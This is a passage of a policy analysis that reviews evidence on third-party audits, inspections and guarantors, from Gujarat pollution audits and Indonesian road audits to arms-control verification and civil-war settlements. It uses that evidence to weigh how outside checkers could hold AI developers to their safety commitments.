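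Across all pollutants, 29% of the ordinary readings falsely showed compliance, and the new system cut such false reports by about 80%. At the ordinary plants, 44.3% of the engineers' readings were over the limit but only 15.5% of the auditors' were, so the auditors disclosed roughly 35% of the violations. Under the new system the figures were 38.5% and 33.1%, which implies a detection rate of roughly 86%. Both rates assume that auditors never reported a violation where there was none. In the earlier example, a developer that gave its rival even odds of complying needed a detection rate of 50% before a clean report would persuade it to hold back, a threshold that only the new audits met.

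Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at plants under the new system. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding better auditors, which is encouraging for AI developers, who have few auditors to choose from.

About six months after the last audits, engineers measured the plants again. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system than at the comparison plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, expresses this as a 28% fall. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. Capping the readings from a few extremely dirty comparison plants shrinks the estimate by between a third and a half, though it remains just distinguishable from zero.

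The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the board punished violations. In over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened to close the plant or cut off its power. It did so in under 10% of cases where readings were less than one and a half times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to clean up, even if its auditor reported honestly.

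The experiment tested all the changes as one package, so it can't show which mattered most. Two results suggest that the accuracy bonus and the re-checks each helped. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when the bonus began, and auditors who had recently had a surprise re-check at an ordinary plant became more accurate at such plants. But Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. An auditor with a higher fee and no re-checks can keep the fee and still take a bribe, and an auditor who faces re-checks but depends on clients for work still gains from a reputation for leniency.

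Gujarat then adopted only part of the package. Since 2015 the board's software has assigned auditors at random for a fixed fee, and neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from the organisation that funded the evaluation, reports that the on-site re-checks had still not started. Officials read the audit reports themselves instead. 3ie suggests that shortages of money and staff, and the influence of existing auditors, may have been obstacles. If the parts of the package depend on one another, the 80% figure applies less well to this policy than to the experiment.

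### Village roads in Java

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with public funds, typically about $8,800 per village. Money can disappear from such projects in ways that few villagers would notice, such as through a thinner layer of gravel. Before construction, officials in 283 villages learned that government auditors would certainly examine the project. In the other villages, the chance of an audit was about 4%. The auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

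Olken also tried to strengthen oversight by the villagers. Officials had to account for their spending at public meetings, which few people attended without a written invitation from the village head. In some villages the researchers handed out 300 or 500 invitations to each meeting, and in others they also attached an anonymous comment form to each invitation.

To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They used these quantities, local prices and wages reported by workers to estimate the road's cost, then compared that with what the village said it had spent. The team also built four short roads to measure how much material is lost without theft.

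In villages without a guaranteed audit, 28% of the spending on the main road was missing, compared with 19% in villages with one. Olken puts the average effect at about eight percentage points, although one analysis of the main-road data gives just under five, which could be due to chance. The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits, and villages already audited during construction did no better than those still waiting for an audit. Officials were evidently responding to the prospect of an audit, and engineers at an AI company might do the same.

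Even when an audit was certain to happen, a fifth of the money was still unaccounted for. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly poor paperwork, such as missing receipts, which doesn't prove theft. Courts rarely prosecuted village officials anyway. The audits worked best where the village head faced an election within two years, and there the missing share fell to about 6%.

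In villages that were certain to be audited, the project head's relatives also became 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. The auditors didn't examine hiring. Olken finds some evidence that officials were replacing one kind of corruption with another, though they may have just wanted workers they trusted. An AI company under audit might similarly neglect whatever the auditor's contract leaves out.

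The villagers' meetings had much less effect. Invitations raised attendance by about 40%, but overall missing spending fell by only two or three percentage points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The invitations did substantially reduce missing wages, probably because workers came to defend their own pay, whereas nobody at the meetings had as strong a personal reason to check how much gravel was delivered.

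Comment forms seemed to reduce theft only when schools distributed them. When neighbourhood heads handed them out, the comments were kinder to the project and the missing share of spending didn't fall, so the heads had probably favoured their friends when choosing who got the forms. An evaluator who may interview only company-approved staff has a similar problem.

Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the experiment and found that the meetings and forms had a large effect in villages without a guaranteed audit and none in villages with one. Averaging the two groups had hidden this difference. They argue that credible official monitoring can discourage people from monitoring for themselves. Staff at an AI company might also leave it to the auditor to raise problems, which would be a loss if the auditor saw less than they did.

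### Reviewing pledges in the laboratory

The Paris climate agreement is closer in form to the AI commitments than either of these schemes is. Each country chooses its own pledge, and a review then compares the pledges with one another and with what the countries later do. The Seoul commitments similarly let each company set its own thresholds and invite others to read them.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested pledge and review in a game with group targets, individual pledges and actual contributions. Review was more likely to change the targets and pledges than the contributions. Even where it raised average contributions, the increase was small.

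The result fits what happened to AI safety frameworks. By 2026, developers had written fuller documents but weakened their promises to pause. A player who hears criticism can improve a pledge without spending money, but has to spend more to contribute more. Results depend on the rules of the game, however, and some other versions of pledge and review have raised contributions more. Players also can't lose customers or employees, so a game may understate how much criticism affects a company.

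### Publicity about a neighbour

There is better evidence for that from American workplaces. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that inspects them, began issuing press releases about serious violators. According to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*, OSHA issued a release when a fine was at least $40,000 and sent it to local media and trade publications.

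The cut-off created something close to an experiment. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, except that only the first gets a press release. If the first workplace's neighbors then become safer than the second's, publicity is the likely reason. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) found that workplaces near one named in a press release substantially improved their compliance and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

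The evidence suggests that employers feared how their own workers would respond. According to a research highlight from the American Economic Association, weaker unions and the decline of local news may reduce the effect Johnson found, though workers can now use social media.

Frontier AI developers also depend on staff who can easily leave for a rival, and angry employees helped force OpenAI to back down over its exit agreements in 2024. But an unsafe factory injures its own workers, while most of the people an unsafe AI model might harm don't work for its developer. OSHA's releases also followed a legal inspection and a fine, so they were much harder to dismiss than a poor grade from a nonprofit. Other employers knew that the same inspectors could visit them.

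### Responsible Care

The chemical industry has made voluntary safety promises for much longer than the AI industry. Its Responsible Care program began after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, when gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in India. The American industry association required its members to follow codes of conduct, including one on preventing pollution. For years it did not require outside certification and had no effective way to punish members who ignored the codes.

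King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme were reducing their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox described a sample of 1,500 companies and an adjustment for plant size and product type. Georgia-Pacific, a member, replied that it still considered the programme effective. King and Lenox concluded that companies' opportunism can overcome even a powerful industry association, and that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

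Companies had chosen whether to join, so members might have improved slowly because they faced harder problems to begin with, rather than because of the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to account for this selection effect in a larger study of 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership in Responsible Care raised plants' pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16%. To isolate the part of membership that had nothing to do with the plant itself, they used predictors such as conditions at the owner's other plants. These conditions help to predict whether a plant is in the programme, but shouldn't directly affect how much it pollutes. The method fails if they do, for instance through a shared manager or budget. Still, two studies with different methods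 found no sign that the early programme reduced pollution.

One possible reason is that membership gave a company some goodwill whether or not it behaved well, which reduced the pressure to improve. Signing the White House Accord could have the same effect.

The programme did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* that members' plants had fewer of them. Accidents cost the American chemical industry $3 billion to $5 billion a year and explosions are hard to hide, whereas pollution mostly harms other people. A voluntary code may therefore help companies do what is already in their interest. For an AI developer, that would include protecting its model weights, but holding back a profitable model is more like cutting pollution.

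In 2005 the association began requiring every member to be certified by an independent third party. King later argued, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that successful programmes have clear and impartial evaluation, often by third parties, and face outside pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. Citing a government report, he also thinks that his and Lenox's criticism helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. If so, outside researchers helped change the scheme's rules, which may matter more than changing one company's behaviour.

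Showing that certification itself made plants safer requires comparing accidents before and after it was introduced. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* compares accidents at members and similar non-members before and after 2005, using data on 1,460 facilities from 1995 to 2010. This rules out causes that affected the whole industry, such as a recession. Researchers could compare the Accord's signatories with Amazon and Microsoft in the same way, provided they collect data from before the auditors arrived.

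### When companies police themselves

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had committed to regulating themselves. Those that had were more likely to follow through when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and less likely when they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions.

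These two findings are compatible. A company that signs because an official has just threatened it may mainly want to end the threat, and signing is enough to do that. Regular surveillance continues after the signing, and if it covers competitors too, a company that spends money on compliance has less reason to fear that its competitors are avoiding the expense. The White House task force has so far issued warnings more than it has monitored companies, and this evidence suggests it should do the reverse.

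Facilities with a poor record were also significantly less likely to keep their promises. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement. Their study is weaker evidence of causation than the two field experiments, because regulators don't choose at random whom to watch. A company's record is still a better guide than its promises to where auditors should spend their time, and trackers can supply part of that record cheaply.

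### From factories to AI developers

The schemes differ in several respects at once, which makes it hard to credit any single feature.

| Scheme | Who chose the checker | Who heard the result | Who could punish | Effect on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's experimental audits | A lottery | The plant and the regulator | The regulator | The dirtiest plants polluted less |
| Java's guaranteed audits | The government | Officials and an open village meeting | Neighbours and voters, rarely courts | Missing money fell by about eight points |
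| Java's invitations | Villagers checked for themselves | The village meeting | The village meeting | Little overall, though fewer wages went missing |
| OSHA's press releases | The government | Local and trade media | The regulator and workers | Other workplaces became safer |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | No outside checker required | Nobody outside | Nobody, in practice | More pollution, but fewer accidents |
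| White House Accord | The company | A committee of the company's board | Nobody named | Too early to tell |

The clear successes all had a checker whom the inspected party hadn't chosen and someone who could penalize a bad result, and the Accord has neither. Publicity helped in Java and at American workplaces, but in both cases it came with official inspection, so these studies don't show what publicity would do alone.

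AI developers could easily copy the idea of a common fund for auditors' fees. With five frontier developers in the Accord, even well-funded audits would cost each of them very little compared with training a model. But AI evaluators depend on developers for access as well as money, so they would also need a right of access.

Random assignment would be harder to apply to frontier AI developers. In the second year of the Gujarat experiment, 34 audit firms were working, and more of them wanted to join the new system than it could use, so the board could have disqualified one without much loss. Perhaps half a dozen organisations can now evaluate a frontier developer in any depth. Each has its own speciality, so a lottery might send experts on biological weapons to examine a monitoring system. Disqualifying one of these organisations would also be a serious loss, which makes the threat less believable.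 A public body could instead choose an auditor with the right skills and no close ties to the company.

Auditors of AI companies should probably also stay for longer than a year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor must put a lot of work into learning a client's business, as a financial auditor does with a company's books. They recognise that a few prominent auditors may have more reputation to protect than dozens of obscure ones, as theories of paid certifiers suggest. But they point out that the American markets for corporate audits and credit ratings were very concentrated and still produced unreliable reports.

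Re-checks may be the most useful feature to copy, because they don't require many companies. Re-checking one audit in five would cover only one AI developer a year, but a second team could instead re-check a fifth of the factual statements in every audit. A random sample would probably expose a report with several false statements, just as it would expose a false list of training jobs. The second team would need the same access as the first and no chance of winning its contract. Gujarat used colleges that could not compete to audit the plants in the experiment, and a government testing institute could do the re-checks for AI.

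Re-checking auditors' work is better suited to facts than to judgements. Two engineers with the same instruments should get similar readings from the same chimney, so a large difference suggests that one of them was careless or dishonest. But two honest evaluators might disagree about whether a model's alignment training worked. A re-check could still establish whether a test took place, which model the staff tested, or how many people could copy the weights. An accuracy bonus should depend only on factual questions like these, or it would reward auditors for guessing what the second team will think.

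The fee for the old audits in Gujarat was also a warning sign. It didn't cover the work, so outsiders could have suspected the audits without measuring any pollution. If AI auditors had to publish how many people they used, for how long and at what price, readers could notice when the price was too low for a real audit.

None of these reforms includes a penalty. Unless a regulator acts on the results, as Gujarat's board did with the dirtiest plants, better audits will probably make the Accord's reports more accurate without changing much else. California's attorney general could add some pressure by treating bad audit results as grounds to investigate a company under SB 53.

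It will also be difficult to learn whether any of this works for AI, because the Accord has only six companies. If a lottery gave three of them stricter audits and the audits did nothing, all three would still behave better than the other three one time in 20 by luck. Any less clear-cut result would be weaker evidence. Researchers could learn more by randomising inside each company, since a developer may run hundreds of internal projects under the same security rules. If auditors told a random half of the teams to expect a re-check and then examined both halves, they could find out within months whether expecting an audit changed what the teams did.

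## What inspectors and guarantors did for arms control and peace agreements

States have long promised to limit their weapons, and they have tried many ways of checking on one another. Some promises had no witness. Others had private scientists, a permanent network of sensors, or foreign officers with the right to visit a missile base at short notice. Witnesses were not assigned at random, so these cases are weaker evidence of cause and effect than the audits in Gujarat. But they resemble the case of developers A and B more closely, because the parties were rivals with secrets to protect and a lot to lose if the other side cheated.

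### Two promises that nobody checked

On 27 September 1991, President George H.W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its land-based short-range nuclear weapons overseas. It would also stop carrying tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use in battle, on surface ships and attack submarines in normal circumstances. Mikhail Gorbachev replied eight days later with similar pledges for the Soviet Union, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia in January 1992. Neither side signed a treaty, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* describes the pledges as non-verifiable and as binding politically but not legally. They still led the two sides to withdraw perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons from service, the deepest cut in nuclear arsenals to date.

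The United States completed its withdrawals in 1992 and finished destroying the weapons in 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. Russia's performance is much harder to judge, because estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 ranged from 12,000 weapons to nearly 21,700. In 2007 a Russian general listed cuts of 50% in the air force, 60% in the missile defence troops and 30% on nuclear submarines. Yeltsin had promised cuts of a half, a half and a third in roughly the same categories, so by the general's figures Russia came close to meeting those pledges. The general also said that Russia had removed all tactical nuclear weapons from its ground forces. But Gorbachev had promised to eliminate the army's nuclear shells, and removing them from the army doesn't show that they were destroyed.

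The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that the American estimate of Russia's theatre nuclear warheads is still no more precise than "up to 2,000". Both governments had their own reasons to make these cuts. Bush worried that the Kremlin would lose control of its weapons as the Soviet Union collapsed, and the Kremlin presumably worried about that too. In the game between A and B, each side probably preferred to hold back if the other did.

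The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors either, and the Soviet Union violated it with a secret weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The convention allows a member to complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The West learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

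Unlike the staff of an AI company, Soviet scientists couldn't resign and call a journalist. That may be why it took so long for somebody to talk, even with that many employees.

Neither promise had an outside witness, yet the results were nearly opposite. The Soviet leadership wanted tighter control of its battlefield weapons but wanted to keep its biological ones, and that difference probably mattered more than the lack of inspectors. Inspectors might have exposed the biological programme years earlier, but they might not have stopped it.

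### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly on the ground that nobody could verify a ban. On 28 May 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. The council's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) says the project aimed to show that verification was no obstacle to a moratorium or a ban.

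American seismologists installed their first instruments near Semipalatinsk that July. These formed the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet test site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site* reported that a Soviet team planned to take equipment to Nevada later that year. In September 1987, the American and Soviet scientists set off three large chemical explosions near Semipalatinsk to measure the stations' sensitivity.

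The Americans were private verifiers of a voluntary promise, which makes this the closest historical parallel to METR's work at Anthropic. They can't have caused the Soviet restraint, because the moratorium was already eleven months old when they arrived. Their presence also didn't persuade Washington to stop testing. The Reagan administration wanted to test new weapons whatever Moscow did, like a developer that prefers to break a commitment even when it is sure its rival will keep it. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, and the scientists then had to switch off their instruments during tests.

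Their influence may have come later. In a 2018 Russian retrospective, Amramina and Pilipenko argue that the project got stalled official negotiations moving, showed that the methods worked, and undermined American claims that Soviet tests had exceeded an agreed limit of 150 kilotons. The two governments ran joint verification experiments in 1988 and ratified the treaty containing that limit in 1990. But relations between them were improving on almost every subject in those years, so it is hard to say how much credit the seismologists deserve.

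### A monitor whose treaty isn't in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. It takes effect only after 44 named states ratify it, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not. The treaty's monitoring organisation already operates most of a planned network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories. The stations detect ground tremors, underwater sound and very low-frequency sound in the air, and they sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The organisation shares the data with the states that have signed, but it can't carry out on-site inspections until the treaty is in force.

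North Korea, which had never signed the treaty, kept testing even though the network detected all six of its nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. Sensors can also clear a state of suspicion. In 1997, American officials leaked word of a possible Russian nuclear test. Sykes (1997) explained in *Anatomy of a False Alarm* that no test had taken place, and that seismic arrays built to monitor the treaty could now detect very small earthquakes. This finding removed one reason for a rival to resume its own testing.

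The five established nuclear powers had all stopped testing by the time the network began to take shape. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* gives the dates for four of them: Britain last tested in 1991, the United States stopped in 1992, and France and China stopped in 1996. The network therefore didn't cause them to stop, although it may help keep them from resuming. It also can't settle disputes about the smallest explosions. The US State Department alleges that Russia has conducted experiments with a small nuclear yield, which the treaty would prohibit, and inspectors would probably have to visit the site to check.

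### Counting missiles

Missiles standing in a shed make no noise, so the treaties that limited them needed more cooperation. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. New START, which took effect in 2011, capped the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, with a limit of 1,550 deployed warheads each. Both relied on the same basic procedure:

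1. Each side gives the other a list of its missiles and launchers, with their locations, and updates it regularly. Under New START this happened every six months.
2. Between updates, each side notifies the other when it moves, converts or destroys a listed item.
3. Inspectors visit listed sites at short notice and compare what they find with the list.
4. When a side destroys weapons, it does so in a way that the other can confirm.

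The United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty by mid-1991. Each country could make 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, then 15, and finally 10, and each stationed inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants. New START allowed 18 inspections a year, and its two parties carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications before the system broke down.

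In a typical New START inspection, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile at the base carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. Without the declarations, an inspector who found four warheads on a missile would have had nothing to compare that number with. The hosts could cover the warheads so that the inspectors could count them without learning their design. If a country had secretly put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten such checks in a year, each on a random missile, would have had about a 65% chance of finding at least one of those missiles.

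Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, ten years after the last missiles were gone. The American government later accused Russia of developing a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729. The evidence came from American intelligence, since no inspectors remained. Bugos (2019) reports in *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns* that the State Department concluded that the missile violated the treaty, and that the violation led the United States to withdraw. Withdrawal was a strange penalty, because it also freed Russia to build as many of the missiles as it liked. It was also slow, coming in 2019, five years after Washington first made the accusation in public. That delay fits the argument of the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), whose authors are sceptical of arms control, that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process.

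In 2020, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the State Department found the United States and Russia in full compliance with New START, while accusing Russia of breaking several other agreements. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* describes the two governments' five-year extension of the treaty in 2021. The pandemic had already interrupted inspections by then, and Russia later refused to restart them. It suspended its participation in February 2023. Defence Blog's *Russia violates nuclear pact terms* reports that Russia claimed to be still observing the limits, but that the United States could no longer verify this without inspections and data. The treaty expired in February 2026.

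### What Iraq left off its list

Inspectors who check only what is declared can miss what is left out. Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material and found it in order, while Iraq ran a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work took place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a site that the inspectors visited. The agency could in principle ask for special inspections elsewhere, but it had no evidence that would have prompted it to. Iraq's declarations were largely correct but badly incomplete, as a developer's would be if it accurately listed some training jobs and omitted ten others.

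Inspectors discovered the programme only after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and the Security Council had given them far greater powers. The agency then wrote a model agreement for other states, the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site with a day's notice, or as little as two hours' if they are already there. They can also take swabs to look for traces of undeclared work, which provide the sort of independent evidence needed to check that a declaration is complete. More than 130 states have brought a protocol into force, but a state that plans to cheat can decline to sign one.

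### Why a state with nothing to hide may refuse inspection

Rivals rarely agree to inspection, even when it could spare them an expensive arms race. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to a conflict between transparency and security. Inspectors who can see enough to detect cheating may also see where a country is weak. The country then has to worry that its rival will use this knowledge in a war or an arms race.

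In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches. Leaving out a discount for delay, an agreement deters cheating if

[*s* + *d*(1 − *s*)] × *R* ≥ *sG* − *c*.

Here *s* is the chance that one round of secret work produces the weapon, and *d* is the detection rate. *R* is the reward for honesty, which a cheat loses if exposed, *G* is the gain from having the weapon, and *c* is the cost of the work. The bracketed term is the chance of exposure, since everyone finds out if the weapon succeeds, and the watcher may find out earlier.

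Suppose *R* is 10, *G* is 40 and *c* is 2. If a round of secret work has a 10% chance of success, a detection rate of 11% is enough. The required rate rises to 50% if the chance of success is 20%, and to 73% if it is 25%. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore need much closer inspection.

Suppose also that any inspection with a detection rate above 60% would reveal so much that the watcher would rather attack than keep the agreement. If the watcher needs a detection rate of at least 50%, the two states can settle on one between 50% and 60%. If it needs 73%, no level of inspection satisfies both states, and they arm. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection revealed nothing except compliance, the two sides could always find an agreement, however great the temptation to cheat.

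The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s fit this account well. They had no inspectors, but battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspections, because a country can quickly turn civilian factories and trained men to military use. Britain refused inspections, and its navy minister worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", which would have shown France how little Britain's promise to defend it was worth.

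But ships were easier to count than to weigh. The treaty limit for converted aircraft carriers was 33,000 tons, and two American ones came to nearly 36,000. Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded their announced sizes by about 20%. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) gives these figures and cites a finding that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. The British navy had been confident that it would notice any large excess. An outsider who can see a data centre from the air but can't measure what runs inside is in a similar position.

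Cold War negotiations followed the same pattern. A proposed freeze on nuclear weapons failed in 1964, but similar talks, SALT I, succeeded a few years later, once satellites could count missile silos without anyone's permission. Mobile missiles could hide from satellites, so the INF Treaty needed inspectors. American negotiators first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realised they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The eventual solution confined permanent monitoring to one production plant, where a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted missiles. New START's warhead covers worked on the same principle.

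Iraq shows what happens without such a solution. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that handled both weapons concealment and his personal security. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and was supporting attempts to overthrow him. In recordings that American forces later captured, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. The United States took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003.

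A refusal of access is therefore weaker evidence of guilt than it looks if the refusing party has other secrets in the same place, as frontier developers nearly always do. When OpenAI keeps evaluators out of its internal Slack, it might be hiding a broken promise or protecting a training method, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

The unverified promises test the theory less directly. Coe and Vaynman set aside cases in which a state wouldn't arm even without an agreement, and the reductions of 1991 may be close to that. The biological convention had far too little monitoring to deter a state that wanted the weapons, and it failed to deter one such state. New START is harder to reconcile with the theory, because its inspection system had satisfied both sides for a decade and then collapsed without any change in its rules. Still, President Putin complained in 2023 that the West wanted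 to inspect bomber bases that Ukrainian drones had just attacked. That may have been an excuse, but it is the fear that Coe and Vaynman describe. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (2024), the political scientist Alex Weisiger raises the prior question of why adversaries do or don't negotiate at all.

Coe and Vaynman think a third party could in principle avoid the conflict altogether by inspecting everything and reporting only whether the state complied. Both sides would have to trust it to report honestly and to keep what it saw from leaking. The UN inspectors in Iraq were supposed to be such a third party, which is why the CIA did so much damage by infiltrating them.

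### Guarantors in civil wars

Verifiers only find breaches, while guarantors undertake to punish them. The best-known evidence on guarantors comes from Walter's *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), which tries to explain why 55% of wars between states ended in negotiated settlements between 1940 and 1990, but only 20% of civil wars did. After a war between states, each side keeps its army and can fight again if the other cheats. After a civil war, the two armies have to merge or disband, and whichever side disarms first can't defend itself if the other cheats. Enemies may therefore be unable to disarm even when they agree on everything else.

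Walter examined 41 civil wars, 17 of which involved serious negotiations. She counted a settlement as successful if it ended the war for at least five years.

| Civil wars with negotiations | Settlement lasted | Settlement failed or never came |
|---|---|---|
| Outside guarantee | 6 | 0 |
| No outside guarantee | 2 | 9 |

If guarantees had no effect and had gone to six of the 17 at random, the chance of all six succeeding would have been about 1 in 440. Mediation, ethnic division and the ease of partitioning the country had no clear relationship with success, but a military stalemate did help.

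A credible guarantor, in Walter's account, has an interest in the outcome, enough force to punish either side, and a visible way to show it will act. In Zimbabwe in 1979, the guerrillas signed only after Britain agreed to keep 1,200 Commonwealth troops there until a new government was in place. Their leader, Robert Mugabe, called the troops' presence at his soldiers' assembly points "really vital". Guarantors didn't need to be neutral. White Rhodesians trusted Britain partly because they thought it favoured them. A guarantee could be weaker when the settlement gave both sides a share of power. In Sudan in 1972, the Ethiopian emperor's personal promise was enough, because the agreement left southern officers with half of the southern command.

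Some of Walter's coding is debatable. Walter counts Lebanon's 1976 settlement as a success, although most histories date that civil war from 1975 to 1990. In Chad in 1979, three African countries were to send a force to police the ceasefire, but it did not arrive on schedule and the agreement collapsed. Walter treats this as a war without a guarantee. It could also be counted as a guarantee that failed, and AI companies will need to know what happens when a guarantor doesn't keep its promise. With a sample this small, reclassifying one or two cases makes a real difference to a perfect record.

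Outside powers may also guarantee only the settlements that were likely to last anyway. Walter anticipated this selection effect, and restricting the comparison to wars with negotiations, as in the table, deals with part of it. She also read the individual negotiations and found that the parties usually settled political questions first and then held out for protection, which they wouldn't have needed if their agreement was secure without it. That is good evidence that the parties believed in guarantees. But Dwyer (2017), in *Window for Peace*, found that nobody had yet systematically studied how guarantees come about, and until someone does, it is hard to know how much of the pattern guarantees explain.

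Walter concludes that unarmed observers with no force behind them do little good. Her data hardly test this, because she compares having guarantees with having none, not with having observers. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* questions whether forceful guarantees are necessary. In Nicaragua, one of Walter's six successes, the outside force was 260 unarmed UN peacekeepers and 800 Venezuelan paratroopers. They could hardly have defeated either army, so their value must have come partly from what they could see and report, or from the political consequences of attacking them.

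### Signing what one would have done anyway

Downs and colleagues raise the same doubt about treaties in general. Several scholars had observed that states mostly comply with their treaties even though other states rarely punish violations, and had inferred that punishment isn't very important. Downs and colleagues compare this to judging a school orchestra by its wrong notes. An orchestra that stops rehearsing can make as few mistakes as before if it switches to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they may choose ones that require little of them.

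They therefore propose looking at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires a state to depart from what it would otherwise have done. A deeper treaty makes cheating more profitable, so it needs a heavier penalty. In their illustrative model of two countries that cut tariffs, the threat of two rounds of retaliation can protect a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't protect a cut of more than about 37%.

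Many arms treaties are shallow by this measure. SALT II, which the superpowers signed in 1979, let each side increase its total number of nuclear weapons by 50% to 70%, roughly in line with existing plans. The INF Treaty and the first START treaty, which cut warheads by about 40%, are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain. They reply that the cuts look deep only by comparison with what the Soviet Union would have done, and the Soviet Union soon collapsed. This is more convincing for START, signed months before the collapse, than for the INF Treaty, signed four years earlier by a government that was still building missiles.

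Political change can lead states to comply with treaties as well as sign them. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* reviews U.S. findings from 1984 to 2020 and links Moscow's record to the state of its relations with Washington, from the Cold War through the thaw of the 1990s to the present rivalry. If those relations drove compliance, some treaties with inspectors did well because both sides wanted to cooperate at the time.

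The same test applies to AI commitments. Publishing a safety framework is a shallow commitment for a company that already has a safety team and a legal department, whereas holding back a finished model while rivals release theirs is a deep one. High compliance with the White House Accord in 2027 would be weak evidence that a witness can help hold companies to a deeper commitment.

### States and companies

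Coe and Vaynman expected warships to be much easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar importance, because warships are large and don't look like anything civilian. Frontier AI is like warships in that training a leading model takes chip-filled buildings that satellites can see, but it is like cyber weapons in that the result is a file. Inspectors could confirm that a missile was gone by watching the Soviet Union cut it up, but they can't confirm that a developer has deleted every copy of its model weights, any one of which would be enough for a thief.

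AI developers also have the two features that make the conflict between transparency and security severe. First, they can cheat quickly, because a training run takes months while a battleship took years to build, so a verifier would need a high detection rate. Second, a verifier would have to examine their most valuable secrets, the training code and data, whereas nuclear inspectors can count warheads without seeing the blueprints.

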